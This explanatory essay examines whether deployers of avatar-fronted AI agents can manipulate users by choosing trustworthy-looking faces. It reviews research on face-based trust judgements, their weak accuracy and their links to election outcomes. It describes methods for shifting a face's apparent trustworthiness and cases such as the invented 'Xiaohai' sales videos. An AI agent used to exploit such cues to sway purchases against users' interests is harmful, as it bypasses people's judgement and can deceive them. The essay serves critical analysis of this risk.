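# Trustworthy faces on AI agents and the risk of manipulation

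## What the worry is and how an AI agent gets a face

An avatar-fronted agent is an AI system that talks with people or acts for them, and that appears with a face or body on a screen, in virtual reality or as a robot. The deployer, who puts the agent to work, usually decides what it looks like. People judge a stranger's honesty from the face alone, so the deployer's choice may affect how much users trust the agent and what they do on its advice.

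Suppose a company sells a joint-pain supplement by video call, and an AI system handles every call. Half the callers, picked at random, see a face that most observers would rate as trustworthy, and the other half see one that most would rate as shifty. The voice, wording, price and refund terms are the same. If more people in the first group buy, the face explains the gap, because the supplement's merits and the seller's honesty are the same for both groups. The company would have an obvious reason to keep whichever face sold more.

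### How the face gets onto the agent

Most of these agents are chains of separate programs. Speech recognition turns the user's speech into text. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces a reply. A speech synthesiser turns the reply into sound, and a face renderer uses the sound to make a video of a face with matching lip movements and expression.

Arora, Lodha and Siddharth (2026), in *Wait for It*, built a simple AI agent with a face for an experiment in virtual reality. Participants put on a headset and talked in a virtual café to "Alex", a ready-made avatar cast as a childhood friend. Google's speech recognition transcribed what they said, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model wrote the answer, a filter removed formatting marks and emoji, and a synthetic voice spoke the result while the avatar ran its speaking animation. This process took about two seconds on average,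 whereas the usual gap between turns in spoken English is around a quarter of a second. The researchers tried covering the wait with a spoken "hmm", a loading spinner above Alex's head, or a preset gesture such as tapping his fingers on the table. The gestures made Alex seem more lifelike, while the spinner made him seem less human. The result is tentative because the study had only 18 participants, mostly around 21 years old, but Arora and colleagues use it to recommend that designers make the agent behave like a person who is thinking and leave out the spinner.

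Commercial systems add more components. Tavus, a company that sells conversational video agents, uses one model to decide when to speak and another to read the user's tone, gaze and facial expression. Its renderer takes 134 milliseconds to turn audio into video, by the company's own figures, and can produce a new face from a single image.

The last link matters here because a deployer can replace it without changing the others. *AVTR-1* (2026), an open set of tools for live avatars, keeps the face separate from the voice agent. An outside voice agent interprets the user's speech and produces the reply as sound. AVTR-1 cuts the sound into fixed-length pieces, draws frames to match, and keeps drawing frames during silences so that the face does not freeze. The language model does not need any information about which face is on the screen. The supplement company's two-face set-up is therefore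 easy to build, and since AVTR-1 covers everything needed to run a session locally, the company would not have to rent the face from a vendor.

Animating a face that listens convincingly is harder than animating one that talks. Earlier renderers that could do both needed future audio from the other party, which isn't available in a live call. *EmbodiedHead* (Zhang, Shen and Li, 2026) removes the need for future audio by labelling each frame as listening or speaking, which also stops the mouth from twitching while the user talks. *Avatar Forcing* (2026) animates a still portrait in response to the user's speech, head movements and expression, with a delay of about half a second.

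Some newer systems merge parts of the chain. *JAVIS* (2026) generates the voice and facial motion together, instead of animating the face after the speech is ready. Its first response arrives about 200 times sooner than that of the chained system it was compared with, but it does not yet react while the user is talking. Griffin, which Tavus presented in October 2026, is a single model that takes in video and produces video. In the company's own test, 48% of people thought it was human after a one-minute call. The face may no longer be a separate part of a model like that, so it is unclear whether researchers could change the face without also changing the timing and tone. They would need to do this to test the effect of the face alone.

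### Where people meet these agents

Customer service is the best-documented use. On 24 September 2026 Google gave its conversational AI what *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar* (Chang and Zheng, 2026) calls a near real-time visual presence. *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars want to make support bots feel more human* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the avatar switches between 97 languages and can operate other software during the conversation, for instance checking a guest into a hotel while the guest talks about something else. Google sells it only to subscribers of its business service. The avatar is selectable, and *Google gives Gemini Live a face with new talking AI avatars* (The News International, 2026) describes the video as a layer on top of the speech model, so this face too can be removed. *Google Launches Conversational Avatar* (MediaPost, 2026) quotes Google's aim of giving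 companies "distinct visual identities to fit their brand", which means the business chooses the face its customers see.

Other vendors sell similar products. Synthesia's *Interactive Avatar API* lets developers put a photorealistic, lip-synced avatar into their own websites, and the company advertises a catalogue of more than 230 avatars. It is less clear how much of this technology reaches ordinary customers. In *Ki-Avatare im Kundenkontakt*, a July 2026 article in the German marketing magazine W&V, Fuchs features Qatar Airways' avatar Sama but warns marketing chiefs of a gap between trade-fair displays and real customer contact.

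There is less evidence about the use of AI agents with faces in health, tutoring and companionship. Tavus offers agents for healthcare, sales, job interviews and staff training, and sells companions to individuals. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) cites research on AI agents as teaching aids, healthcare assistants and sources of social support, but it counts text chatbots and robots as well as avatars. A vendor's product list shows what a clinic or a school could buy, but we can't tell from it how many patients or pupils now talk to a generated face.

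According to PYMNTS's *AI Voice Agents Take Over the Retail Sales Floor* (2026), a Japanese retailer's voice agent, which had no face, guided 30,000 shoppers through appliance purchases in two weeks. If a well-chosen face led one in a hundred of those shoppers to buy something they would not otherwise have bought, the retailer would make 300 extra sales every two weeks, and no individual shopper would notice anything odd. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented for illustration, but it shows how an effect too small to matter in a single conversation could still matter to the company deploying the agent.

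### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Vonschallen and colleagues define persuasion broadly, as any process that creates or changes feelings, thoughts or behaviour, so it includes both a doctor's explanation and a con artist's patter. Manipulation is narrower, covering only influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving reasons. Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false.

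A pleasant face can fall under any of these headings or none, and the picture alone is not enough to tell which. If the supplement company takes the first face in the catalogue and it does not change what anyone feels, thinks or buys, the face has not influenced anybody. If a clinic chooses a friendly face so that nervous patients stay on the line long enough to hear the reasons for a blood test, and the patients then weigh those reasons for themselves, that is persuasion, and few people would object to it. Now suppose the company tries forty faces and keeps one because it sells the supplement to people who would have turned it down on the facts. That is a fair example of manipulation. It need not involve deception, since every sentence on the call may be true and every caller may know that the agent is an AI. If the company also puts the face in a nurse's uniform and lets callers believe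 that a nurse is on the line, it deceives them as well.

The psychology of persuasion gives some support to treating faces with suspicion, though less than it first appears. The elaboration likelihood model, a standard theory, describes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, people think through the arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on surface cues, such as how attractive the speaker is, because they lack the motivation or ability to think the message through. Attitudes formed this way tend to be less lasting. A rival theory that Vonschallen and colleagues also describe, the Unimodel, makes it harder to equate the peripheral route with manipulation. It has only one route, on which people weigh both arguments and cues as evidence in the same process of reasoning.

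On that second view, a caller who trusts the face is reasoning roughly that people who look like this tend to be honest, so this seller is probably honest. But the face is poor evidence, because it belongs to nobody and its look has no connection with how the agent will behave. The deployer can know this, while the caller may never think of it. This view seems to better explain what would be wrong with the forty-face procedure, since it does not depend on the caller being lazy or distracted.

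An obvious objection is that firms have always hired personable sales staff and put them in good suits, and hardly anyone calls that manipulation. But a human representative has a reputation to lose and can refuse to say something false, and no firm can give the same representative forty different faces and count the sales under each. These are differences of degree, however, and how much they matter depends on how large the effect of a face turns out to be.

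### Invented strangers and stolen faces

Public discussion of generated faces has mostly been about deepfakes, in which software makes a real person appear to say or do something they never did. A deepfake of a celebrity or a relative works because the viewer recognizes the person and already has feelings about them. Viewers don't already know the face of the supplement company's agent, so they have to come to trust it as they would a stranger's.

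One line of business on Chinese video platforms has moved from the first kind to the second. Huxiu's *从假靳东到AI小海* (2026) traces it to 2020, when many accounts combined photographs and interview clips of the actor Jin Dong with a synthetic voice, and a 61-year-old woman left home to find him. A later figure, "Natasha", was a Chinese-speaking Russian who sold Russian food and whose face was copied from a Ukrainian video blogger. This case falls between the two kinds, because the face was stolen but the blogger's fame was hardly what sold the food. The latest figure, a tearful student called Xiaohai, is wholly invented.

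In *卖惨博同情、高价带货，批量“AI小海”正收割“姨姨妈妈”们*, Qi (2026) reports for the Beijing News on Xiaohai, an AI-generated boy whose face appears on many unrelated accounts. He addresses older women as "auntie mum", tells them his father is in hospital or he is losing a sales contest, and asks them to buy cooking oil. The oil costs 99 yuan through his link and 60 to 70 elsewhere. Makers of the goods told the reporter they pay commissions of 52 to 55%. Using an online tutorial, the reporter made a Xiaohai video and posted it on two platforms in under twenty minutes. Within about a day, it had more than 4,000 views and the account had gained over 60 followers. People kept ordering even though most of the Xiaohai videos were labelled as AI-generated.

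This case is weak evidence about faces. The videos are recordings, so nobody converses with Xiaohai, and his hard-luck story and the loneliness of his audience may account for most of the sales. The case does show that an invented person with no existing fame can attract paying customers and can be made in minutes.

It also shows why the usual remedy for deepfakes does little here. When someone steals a face, there is a victim who can complain and an original to check against. Tavus says it uses every likeness with permission, which protects the person who lent the face but not the person looking at it.

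### The argument in five claims

The worry holds in full only if all of the following claims are true, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

1. **People infer trustworthiness from faces.** The argument does not need them to be wrong about other human beings. Even if honest people did tend to look honest, an agent's face would be no guide to its conduct, because the deployer chose the face separately.
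2. **The inference moves decisions.** Rating a face as trustworthy on a scale from one to nine costs nothing. Handing over money or a vote is another matter, and people might set their first impression aside once something is at stake.
3. **A deployer can choose the face at almost no cost.** Catalogues, single-image renderers and the Beijing News reporter's twenty minutes settle half of this. The other half is whether a deployer can tell in advance which face people will trust, and produce one to order.
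4. **The effect survives conversation and the knowledge that the agent is an AI.** Ten minutes of talk give the user much better evidence than a glance does, and someone who knows that the face belongs to nobody has good grounds to discount it. Much of the research on facial trustworthiness used photographs of human strangers, so the step from that research to AI agents is least secure at this point.
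5. **The face adds something to what the words already do.** Language models can persuade people through text alone. If the text does nearly all the work, the face is decoration, and rules about faces would leave most of the influence where it was.

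## How people judge trustworthiness from a face in a fraction of a second

Psychologists call it a trait inference when people conclude from a stranger's looks that he or she has a lasting quality, such as honesty or competence. In *First impressions*, Willis and Todorov (2006) measured how little time this takes. They ran five experiments, one each for attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness. Participants saw unfamiliar faces for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds and judged the trait. The researchers then compared these answers with judgements of the same faces that people had made with no time limit.

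For all five traits, judgements after a tenth of a second correlated highly with untimed ones, and longer exposure did not significantly raise the correlation. As exposure increased from 100 to 500 milliseconds, participants judged the faces more negatively, answered faster and felt more confident. Between 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, their judgements hardly changed, but for some traits their confidence kept rising. Willis and Todorov suggest that the extra time may simply boost confidence. With more time, people also formed more differentiated impressions and relied less on a single overall judgement.

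These experiments compare one judgement of a face with another judgement of the same face. Nobody checked whether the people pictured were honest or competent, so the results show how quickly people form impressions and how closely those impressions agree, not how accurate they are. The rise in confidence isn't evidence of accuracy either, because people can be confident in impressions that are wrong. *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* (2025) links confidence in facial impressions to a general trust in one's own intuition.

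Later research has changed the timing a little. In their review *Face evaluation*, Todorov, Oh and colleagues (2025) estimate that people need to see a face for 150 to 200 milliseconds to judge its trustworthiness, compared with about 50 to judge its age. They distinguish qualities that people read from a face, like age, from those they read into it, like trustworthiness.

People also form these impressions without trying to. Todorov and colleagues describe an experiment in which Verosky and colleagues (2020) showed participants six faces a second, occasionally including one that looked more or less trustworthy than the rest. Participants were watching for colour changes in a small cross, but electrodes on the scalp still recorded a consistent response to the different face. Mileva and colleagues (2018) tested a situation closer to a video call. They told listeners to ignore a picture of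 a face and judge a speaker by voice alone, but the face still affected their answers, as Over and Cook (2026) report in *Understanding the role of cultural learning in the emergence of first impressions*. Users of Alex, Arora and colleagues' virtual friend, waited two seconds for a reply, which is ten times as long as it takes to form an impression of his face.

### Two dimensions and a direction

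Oosterhof and Todorov (2008), in *The functional basis of face evaluation*, worked out what these judgements have in common. They gave 55 students photographs of amateur actors with neutral expressions and asked them to write down whatever came to mind. Fourteen traits covered about two thirds of the 1,134 descriptions. Another 327 people rated 66 such photographs on those traits and on dominance. The researchers dropped two of the traits because raters agreed too little on them.

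Ratings on the remaining thirteen overlapped heavily. For example, people tended to find responsible-looking faces attractive and unaggressive. Oosterhof and Todorov applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping scales with a few independent ones. One new scale ran from bad to good and accounted for 63.3% of the variation in the average ratings. Another ran from submissive to dominant and accounted for 18.3%. The researchers then recalculated both scales without the trustworthiness and dominance ratings. Trustworthiness still correlated at .92 with the good–bad scale, and dominance at .87 with the submissive–dominant scale, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

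When people rate how trustworthy a face looks, they are mostly rating whether it makes a good impression overall. Attractiveness, for instance, correlated with trustworthiness at .79. Oosterhof and Todorov add that their model fits best when the situation gives people no reason to look for a particular quality, such as competence in a political candidate. Researchers also disagree about the number of dimensions. Lin, Keles and Adolphs argue for four in *Four dimensions characterize comprehensive trait judgments of faces*. But this dispute affects the good–bad dimension least, since Todorov and colleagues report that it comes out first in every analysis of this kind.

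The next step was to change a face's apparent trustworthiness deliberately, which required describing faces as numbers. Oosterhof and Todorov used FaceGen, a program based on laser scans of real faces, and described the shape of each face with 50 numbers. Each face is then a point in a 50-dimensional "face space", where similar faces lie close together. No single number stands for the nose or the eyebrows, because each one alters the whole face slightly. The researchers generated 300 random faces, asked 29 students to rate how trustworthy they looked, and calculated the direction through the space that best raised the average rating. If *v* stands for that direction, anyone can adjust any face in the space with a simple sum:

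new face = old face + *k* × *v*

Here *k* is how far to move the face, in standard deviations. A positive *k* makes the face look more trustworthy, and a negative *k* makes it look less so.

In an invented face space with two numbers per face instead of 50, suppose the original face is (0.5, −1.0) and the trustworthy direction is (0.8, 0.6). Moving the face by 1.5 along that direction gives (0.5 + 1.5 × 0.8, −1.0 + 1.5 × 0.6), which is (1.7, −0.1). Moving it by −1.5 gives (−0.7, −1.9), a less trustworthy-looking version of the same face. Neither move changes the face's score on a direction at right angles to the trustworthy one. Here that direction is (−0.6, 0.8), and all three faces score −1.1 on it. Oosterhof and Todorov rotated the dominance direction by 28 degrees to put it at right angles to trustworthiness, so that they could change how trustworthy a face looked without moving it along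 the dominance direction.

To check the model, the researchers made seven versions of each of 20 new faces, ranging from −4.5 to +4.5 standard deviations in trustworthiness, and showed them to new raters. The raters easily told the less trustworthy versions apart. Their ratings generally rose along the scale, but levelled off and even fell slightly at the trustworthy end.

Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, used the model on photographs of real people and got a similarly lopsided result. They shifted the shape of each face 30% of the way towards a trustworthy-looking or an untrustworthy-looking model face. The original faces averaged 2.89 on a seven-point scale. Shifting them towards the trustworthy-looking face raised the average by 0.36 points, to 3.25, while an equal shift towards the untrustworthy-looking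 face lowered it by 0.57, to 2.32.

This suggests that a deployer gains more by avoiding a shifty-looking face than by perfecting a pleasant one. It also means that the supplement company's test, which compared a trustworthy face with a shifty one, would overstate the gain from replacing an ordinary face with a trustworthy one.

### Why some faces look trustworthy

To see which features change along the trustworthiness direction, Oosterhof and Todorov exaggerated faces by eight standard deviations each way and asked 19 adults in a shopping mall to name the expressions. The adults saw the unaltered faces as neutral, the extremely untrustworthy ones as angry and the extremely trustworthy ones as happy. Yet all 300 faces used to build the model had neutral expressions, and the researchers had fixed the corners of the mouth in a neutral position. The original raters had evidently been responding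 to faint resemblances to a smile or a scowl.

Trustworthy-looking faces in these models also have a larger gap between the eyes and eyebrows, and they look more feminine and more baby-faced. The evidence on femininity is mixed, however. In *Assessing the roles of shape prototypicality and sexual dimorphism in ratings* (2023), participants rated faces with more unusual shapes as less trustworthy, but the masculinity or femininity of the shape made no significant difference.

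Oosterhof and Todorov explain the resemblance to emotion as overgeneralisation. Quickly noticing whether someone is angry or friendly helps predict what they are about to do. But some people's faces slightly resemble a smile or a scowl even at rest, and observers mistake the resemblance for a lasting trait, so a man with low brows seems hostile. On this account, reading emotion can be valuable and accurate even if the character judgements it leads to are not. Todorov and colleagues cite Engell, Todorov and Haxby (2010) as support. After looking at angry faces for a while, people judged neutral faces to be more trustworthy, and after looking at happy faces they judged them to be less so. We would expect this if people use the same mental process to judge emotion and trustworthiness.

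Over and Cook put much more weight on learning. In their theory, Trait Inference Mapping, people store faces in one mental space and character traits in another, and link a type of face to a trait when the two keep appearing together. Some links come from personal experience, so someone who had a kind teacher may expect kindness from people who look like that teacher.

Shared impressions are harder to explain by learning, because real faces hardly predict character and so give people little to learn from. Over and Cook argue that people also learn from picture books, films, cartoons and propaganda, where looks predict character far better than they do in life. Film villains, for example, are disproportionately bald or scarred, and millions of children who see the same villains learn the same false link between looks and character.

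Several findings support this account. People judge those who wear glasses to be more intelligent, and Eggleston and colleagues (2021) found that they do so after only 100 milliseconds, even when told to ignore the glasses. Glasses are too recent for this habit to have evolved, so fast, automatic judgements can be learned. In a separate experiment, Eggleston's team showed five- to seven-year-olds some faces next to smiling children and others next to fearful children. The participants later rated new faces as more trustworthy if they resembled the faces shown next to smiling children. Scott and colleagues (2014) compared 12 societies and found that people in more urbanised ones linked masculine faces with aggression more strongly. Urbanisation accounted for about 90% of the differences between societies, but that figure could easily be too high because the study covered only 12 of them.

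The best evidence for an inborn tendency comes from babies. Jessen and Grossmann (2016) found that seven-month-olds looked longer at faces that adults rated as trustworthy, a preference they are unlikely to have learned from films. But Eggleston and colleagues (2022) showed the same faces to adults, who thought the trustworthy ones looked happier and the untrustworthy ones angrier, so the babies may just have preferred happy-looking faces.

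The emotion account seems stronger for the trustworthiness direction, since exaggerating it quickly produces a smile. Over and Cook accept that emotion matters a great deal here, but they object to the word "overgeneralisation" because they think the observer is seeing a faint expression and judging by it, which is reasonable with a real smile. They mainly dispute the further claim that people are born linking the fixed structure of a face with character. One could watch a real person's face over time to find out whether the mouth is smiling or just shaped that way, but Over and Cook point out that for a synthetic face there is no such fact to find out.

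If people learn these habits, they might be able to unlearn them, but the results are mixed. Over and Cook report that Chua and Freeman (2021) weakened people's facial stereotypes through training, whereas Jaeger, Todorov and others (2020) found that the stereotypes resisted change. Over and Cook speculate that training may change judgements of facial structure but not judgements of expression. If they are right, training would help least with a face that looks trustworthy because it seems to smile slightly.

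### How far people agree

Studies of faces often report very high agreement between raters, but the usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, is easy to misread. It measures how closely the average ratings of one group would match those of another group of the same size, and averaging removes individual disagreements. If any two raters typically have a correlation of *r*, the alpha for *n* raters is roughly

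alpha = *n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With 30 raters and a modest average correlation between them (*r*) of .3, alpha is .93. Oosterhof and Todorov reported an alpha of .81 for the 29 students who rated the computer-generated faces, which implies, by the same formula, that two students' ratings typically had a correlation of only about .13.

Photographs of real people vary more than those generated faces did, and raters agree about them somewhat more. According to Williams and Garrido (2025), two people's social judgements of the same faces usually correlate at about .3 to .4, while one person's ratings of the same faces on two occasions correlate at about .7. Most of the disagreement between people therefore comes from differences in taste, which are fairly consistent for each person, rather than from carelessness.

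Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017), in *The Unique Contributions of Perceiver and Target Characteristics in Person Perception*, used about 700,000 ratings of some 3,000 face images by some 7,000 people to measure how much ratings depend on the rater and how much on the face. They separated three sources of variation: some raters are more generous to everyone, some faces get better ratings from everyone, and some raters like particular faces that others don't. Judgements of character depended more on the rater than judgements of appearance, such as youthfulness, did. The rater mattered less when a face showed a stronger emotion.

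Todorov and colleagues estimate that differences between the faces themselves explain less than 10% of the variation in trustworthiness judgments, after removing random inconsistency. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (Albohn, Martinez and Todorov, 2023) also found that individual taste outweighs shared taste in judgments of trustworthiness, while the reverse is true of masculinity. The shared part grows when the faces are more varied and when people answer yes or no instead of using a scale. A customer deciding whether to buy is also giving a yes-or-no answer, so rating scales may understate how much customers agree, although no one in these studies was making a purchase.

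These figures don't contradict the two-dimensional model, because it describes average ratings. The supplement company could use the model to predict which face will do better across ten thousand callers, but it predicts any one caller's reaction poorly.

A deployer might also try to fit the face to the individual. Todorov and colleagues describe a method for modelling what one person finds trustworthy, and these personal models predict that person's ratings of new faces better than models based on other people's ratings. The method needs many ratings from that person, and there seems to be no easy shortcut. According to Chicago Booth's account of the research, simple demographics like race and gender do not predict these preferences, and the face people find trustworthy in a babysitter is quite different from the one they find trustworthy in a financial adviser.

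Different groups of people give the same faces similar average trustworthiness ratings, even years apart and across much of the world. Todorov and colleagues found a correlation of .88 between the average ratings of two groups who judged the same faces more than ten years apart. The largest cross-cultural test, *To which world regions does the valence–dominance model of social perception apply?* (Jones, DeBruine and colleagues, 2021), repeated Oosterhof and Todorov's procedure with 11,570 participants in 41 countries, grouped into 11 regions. Average trustworthiness ratings from any two regions correlated at between .71 and .96.

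The two-dimensional model fitted well across regions when Jones and colleagues used the original method, which forces the dimensions to be independent of each other. When they used a method that lets the dimensions overlap, the results were much less uniform. People around the world thus largely agree on which faces look trustworthy, but trustworthiness may not relate to other traits in the same way everywhere.

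Over and Cook suspect that expressions inflate even this agreement, since people everywhere recognise a smile. They also cite a study by Zebrowitz and colleagues (2012) of the Tsimane, an isolated people in Bolivia. American students agreed strongly with one another about how dominant and how warm some white American men looked, but the Tsimane raters did not agree significantly on equivalent questions about the same faces. Unlike the students, the Tsimane did not see baby-faced men as warmer. Familiarity also affects trust. Sofer and colleagues (2017) made faces that ranged from typically Japanese to typically Israeli, and participants in each country trusted faces typical of their own country most. A company that sells in several countries would therefore have a reason to use a different face in each.

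### Whether trustworthy-looking people are more honest

People could all agree on how trustworthy a face looks and still be wrong. Validity is how well a judgement from the face matches the person's real conduct, and researchers often test it with a trust game. One player may send money to another, the experimenters multiply it, and the receiver decides how much to give back. Since the receiver can keep everything, the amount returned measures trustworthiness when it costs the receiver real money.

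Some studies suggest that these judgments are slightly accurate. Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and De Neys (2013) showed participants photographs of people who had been sent money and had either repaid or betrayed that trust. Participants were more likely to send money to those who had repaid it. In this and similar studies, people identify trustworthy partners about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Face width may be one cue. Stirrat and Perrett (2010) found that men with wider faces were more likely to exploit their partners' trust in an economic game, and that other participants judged them less trustworthy from photographs alone.

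These results have weaknesses. Jaeger and colleagues note that many of the studies reused one set of photographs, and that some deliberately chose the pictures people had judged most accurately before. The results also conflict on details. Bonnefon's team found people more accurate about women, and only when the pictures were cropped to hide hair and clothing, while Tognetti and colleagues (2013) found accuracy only for men, with uncropped pictures. Over and Cook cite Kosinski (2017), who found no meaningful link between face width relative to height and self-reported personality among 137,136 people, though self-reports don't measure what people do with money.

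Jaeger and colleagues tried to resolve the question with new faces and real payments. They photographed 31 receivers, who had already decided how much they would return. In each round, a sender started with 12 Swiss francs and could send 10. The experimenters tripled the money, so the receiver could return anything from 0 to 30. In the main test of validity, 56 senders saw the photographs, cropped to the face but otherwise unaltered, and played one round with each receiver.

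Senders relied on the faces. A receiver who looked one standard deviation more trustworthy had 1.74 times the odds of getting the money. Actual trustworthiness made almost no difference, as receivers who returned one standard deviation more had only 1.05 times the odds (plausible range 0.89 to 1.23). Senders earned an average of 257 francs over the 31 rounds. They would have earned 260 by sending at random, and 310 by never sending, because this group of receivers gave back less than senders risked.

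People may send money out of politeness or because they feel they ought to trust others, rather than because they expect the receiver to send some back. In a second study, Jaeger and colleagues therefore paid 266 students to predict what each receiver had returned. The predictions had no detectable relation to the actual amounts, whether the students saw cropped or uncropped pictures. The only hint of accuracy in the two studies was a very small positive link between senders' trustworthiness ratings after the first game and receivers' real conduct, and it did not reappear in the second study.

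This is strong evidence that the senders gained nothing from seeing those 31 faces, but weaker evidence about faces in general. Although the analysis included thousands of decisions, they concerned only 31 people from one university, and chance could easily hide a small real correlation among so few people.

Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, pooled the available studies in two meta-analyses. Across faces, apparent and actual trustworthiness correlated at .14. Individual observers were more accurate than chance, with an effect of .27. They were worse at judging honesty and whether someone would repay money, the qualities that matter most in a sales call, than at detecting aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness. Foo, Sutherland and colleagues conclude that accuracy this modest is unlikely to be of practical use.

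A correlation of .14 means that looks account for about 2% of the differences in conduct. Oosterhof and Todorov cite one earlier study of actual behaviour in which the figure was 4%. If looks and honesty both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .14 means that someone who always picked the more trustworthy-looking of two strangers would pick the more honest one about 54 or 55 times in 100. This is close to the 55% from the trust games, so the accuracy in the studies that found any is roughly as small as the pooled estimate implies.

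Studies may overstate how accurately people judge trustworthiness from faces. Over and Cook note that people give very different ratings to different photographs of the same person, depending on pose, expression and lighting, so a single photograph is weak evidence of stable character. They also argue that researchers have inflated accuracy by mostly leaving out the faces of people of colour, about whom observers hold unfounded stereotypes. Foo and colleagues also found that most studies were Western.

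If there is a small real link between looking trustworthy and being trustworthy, it need not come from biology. People who meet suspicion all their lives may become less cooperative, which would partly confirm the suspicion. Over and Cook add that the opposite can also happen, since someone with an innocent face may learn to take advantage of it.

Jaeger and colleagues mention a more general reason to doubt that a trustworthy look signals honesty. If a certain look reliably won people's trust, those who had it and kept the money would do better than those who returned it, and the look would gradually stop being a sign of honesty. This process is slow among humans, who mostly can't change their faces, but deployers can choose the faces of their AI agents. Deployers whose products could not win customers on the facts may well have the most to gain from a trustworthy face, so among AI agents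 such a face could even be a sign of worse conduct.

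## Faces and votes

Elections let researchers check whether impressions of faces correlate with a decision that matters. The results are public, the candidates' photographs are easy to find, and people who have never heard of the candidates can give their impressions of the photographs.

In 2005, Todorov and three colleagues at Princeton University tested whether judgments of candidates' faces could predict the results of US congressional elections. They showed students black-and-white head shots of the winner and the runner-up in each race and asked which of the two looked more competent. If a student recognised either face, the researchers discarded the answer. The candidate who looked more competent to most students won in 71.6% of 95 Senate races and 66.8% of 600 House races, where guessing would give 50%. Candidates who looked more competent by a wider margin also tended to win by more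 votes. When 40 participants saw each pair for just one second, their choices still matched the winner in 67.6% of the Senate races.

In *Predicting political elections from rapid and unreflective face judgments*, Ballew and Todorov (2007) studied races for state governor, using even shorter glimpses of the candidates. They had 120 students judge the faces from 89 races held between 1995 and 2002. The majority's choice matched the winner in 59.6% of races when students saw each pair for 100 milliseconds, 68.5% when they had 250 milliseconds, and 62.9% when they could look as long as they liked, differences that could be due to chance. Across all three groups, it matched the winner in 64.0% of races. The researchers then asked 64 students about the 2006 candidates two weeks before the vote, so that victory coverage could not make any winner look familiar. The students' choices predicted 68.6%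 of 35 governors' races and 72.4% of 29 Senate races.

These percentages describe the combined judgements of groups. In the first governors' experiment, individual students picked the winner only about 57% of the time. The average competence judgement explained 7.2% of the variation in the candidates' vote share.

Ballew and Todorov also asked some students to think carefully before choosing. These students took much longer, and their choices matched the winner in 60.0% of races, which is not reliably better than chance, compared with 67.3% for students who had a quarter of a second. This doesn't show that careful thought protects voters from the influence of a face, because these students had only the faces to think about, and their choices still correlated at .78 with other students' quick ones. Ballew and Todorov suggest that deliberation added noise to the first impression without replacing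 it.

### The winning look was competence

The worry about AI agents is mostly about faces that look trustworthy, but the election studies offer almost no direct evidence that such faces win votes. In a 2005 study, Todorov's team had students rate candidates from the 2002 Senate races on seven traits. Combined ratings of competence, intelligence and leadership correlated at .58 with the difference in votes. The correlation was −.09 for honesty and trustworthiness and −.17 for charisma and likability, and neither differs reliably from zero. With at most 33 races, the study could have missed a weak link between looking trustworthy and winning.

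Voters seem to look for the quality they think the job requires. The 2005 team asked 143 people to rate the importance of 13 traits in someone seeking public office, and competence came first. The job's requirements can also change. Ballew and Todorov describe an experiment by Little and colleagues (2007), who used the differences in shape between the faces of George W. Bush and John Kerry to make two new, unrecognisable faces. Participants preferred the Bush-like face to lead the country in wartime and the Kerry-like face in peacetime. They saw the Bush-like face as more masculine and dominant, but less intelligent and forgiving.

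If people respond to AI agents' faces as voters respond to candidates' faces, a deployer would do best to match the face to the role, perhaps with a capable look for a tax adviser and a kind one for a nurse. A rule aimed only at trustworthy-looking faces would then miss part of the problem. But the election studies don't show how many more bottles the supplement company would sell with an honest-looking face.

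Competence may not be the look that matters most in politics. PsyPost's *Study suggests that attractive candidates for the U.S. House of Representatives* describes work by Jäckle's team, which linked success in House elections to physical attractiveness. The link between looking competent and winning also varies between countries. *Competence Judgments Based on Facial Appearance Are Better Predictors of American Elections* compared American races with elections to the Korean Assembly, and looking competent predicted the American results far better.

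### Do good faces win votes, or do winnable seats attract good faces?

All of these results are correlations. Todorov acknowledged this limit in Princeton University's *To determine election outcomes, study says snap judgments are sufficient* (2007), where he said it was "still unclear how these effects operate in the real world".

The main objection is that the link between faces and votes may come from how parties choose candidates. Atkinson, Enos and Hill (2009), in *Candidate Faces and Election Outcomes*, scored the faces of 972 congressional candidates for competence. They found that the party that doesn't hold a seat tends to run more competent-looking candidates in more competitive races. Presumably a winnable seat attracts stronger applicants, and a party with little chance of winning runs whoever is willing to stand.

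This could produce the correlation even if no voter cared about faces. Suppose there are 100 races. In 50 of them the seat is safe, the sitting member always wins, and the challenger looks less competent in 35. In the other 50 the result is a coin toss, and the challenger looks more competent in 30. The more competent-looking candidate then wins 35 of the safe seats and about 25 of the others. The total is about 60%, not far below the 64% that Ballew and Todorov found for governors.

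Ballew and Todorov had checked a related possibility, that sitting governors both look more competent and usually win. Faces predicted the result about equally well whether or not a sitting governor won. This doesn't answer the objection, because challengers who unseat a governor mostly do so in competitive races, where Atkinson and colleagues would expect them to have better faces anyway. In the 54 races with no sitting governor, the more competent-looking candidate won 32, which could easily be chance.

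Atkinson and colleagues then estimated the effect after controlling for the competitiveness of the race and each voter's party, and found that it was smaller. A Senate challenger's face shifted the vote by about 4 percentage points among independents and 1 to 3 among partisans. The challenger's face did not decide the winner in any of the 99 Senate elections they studied. They published a corrigendum in 2010, so these figures are best taken as approximate.

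Another way to test the objection is to check which voters the face seems to affect. If candidates with good faces simply tend to run in winnable seats, they should get extra votes from all kinds of people, since everyone in a state chooses between the same candidates. If voters are using the face, the link between faces and votes should be strongest among people who see the candidates but know little else about them. Lenz and Lawson (2011), in *Looking the Part*, tested this with an internet survey from the 2006 elections. They combined about 10,000 people's voting intentions for each type of race with the competence judgements that Ballew and Todorov's students had made of the same candidates. A 21-item scale measured political knowledge, and nine questions covered how much television people had watched in the past week.

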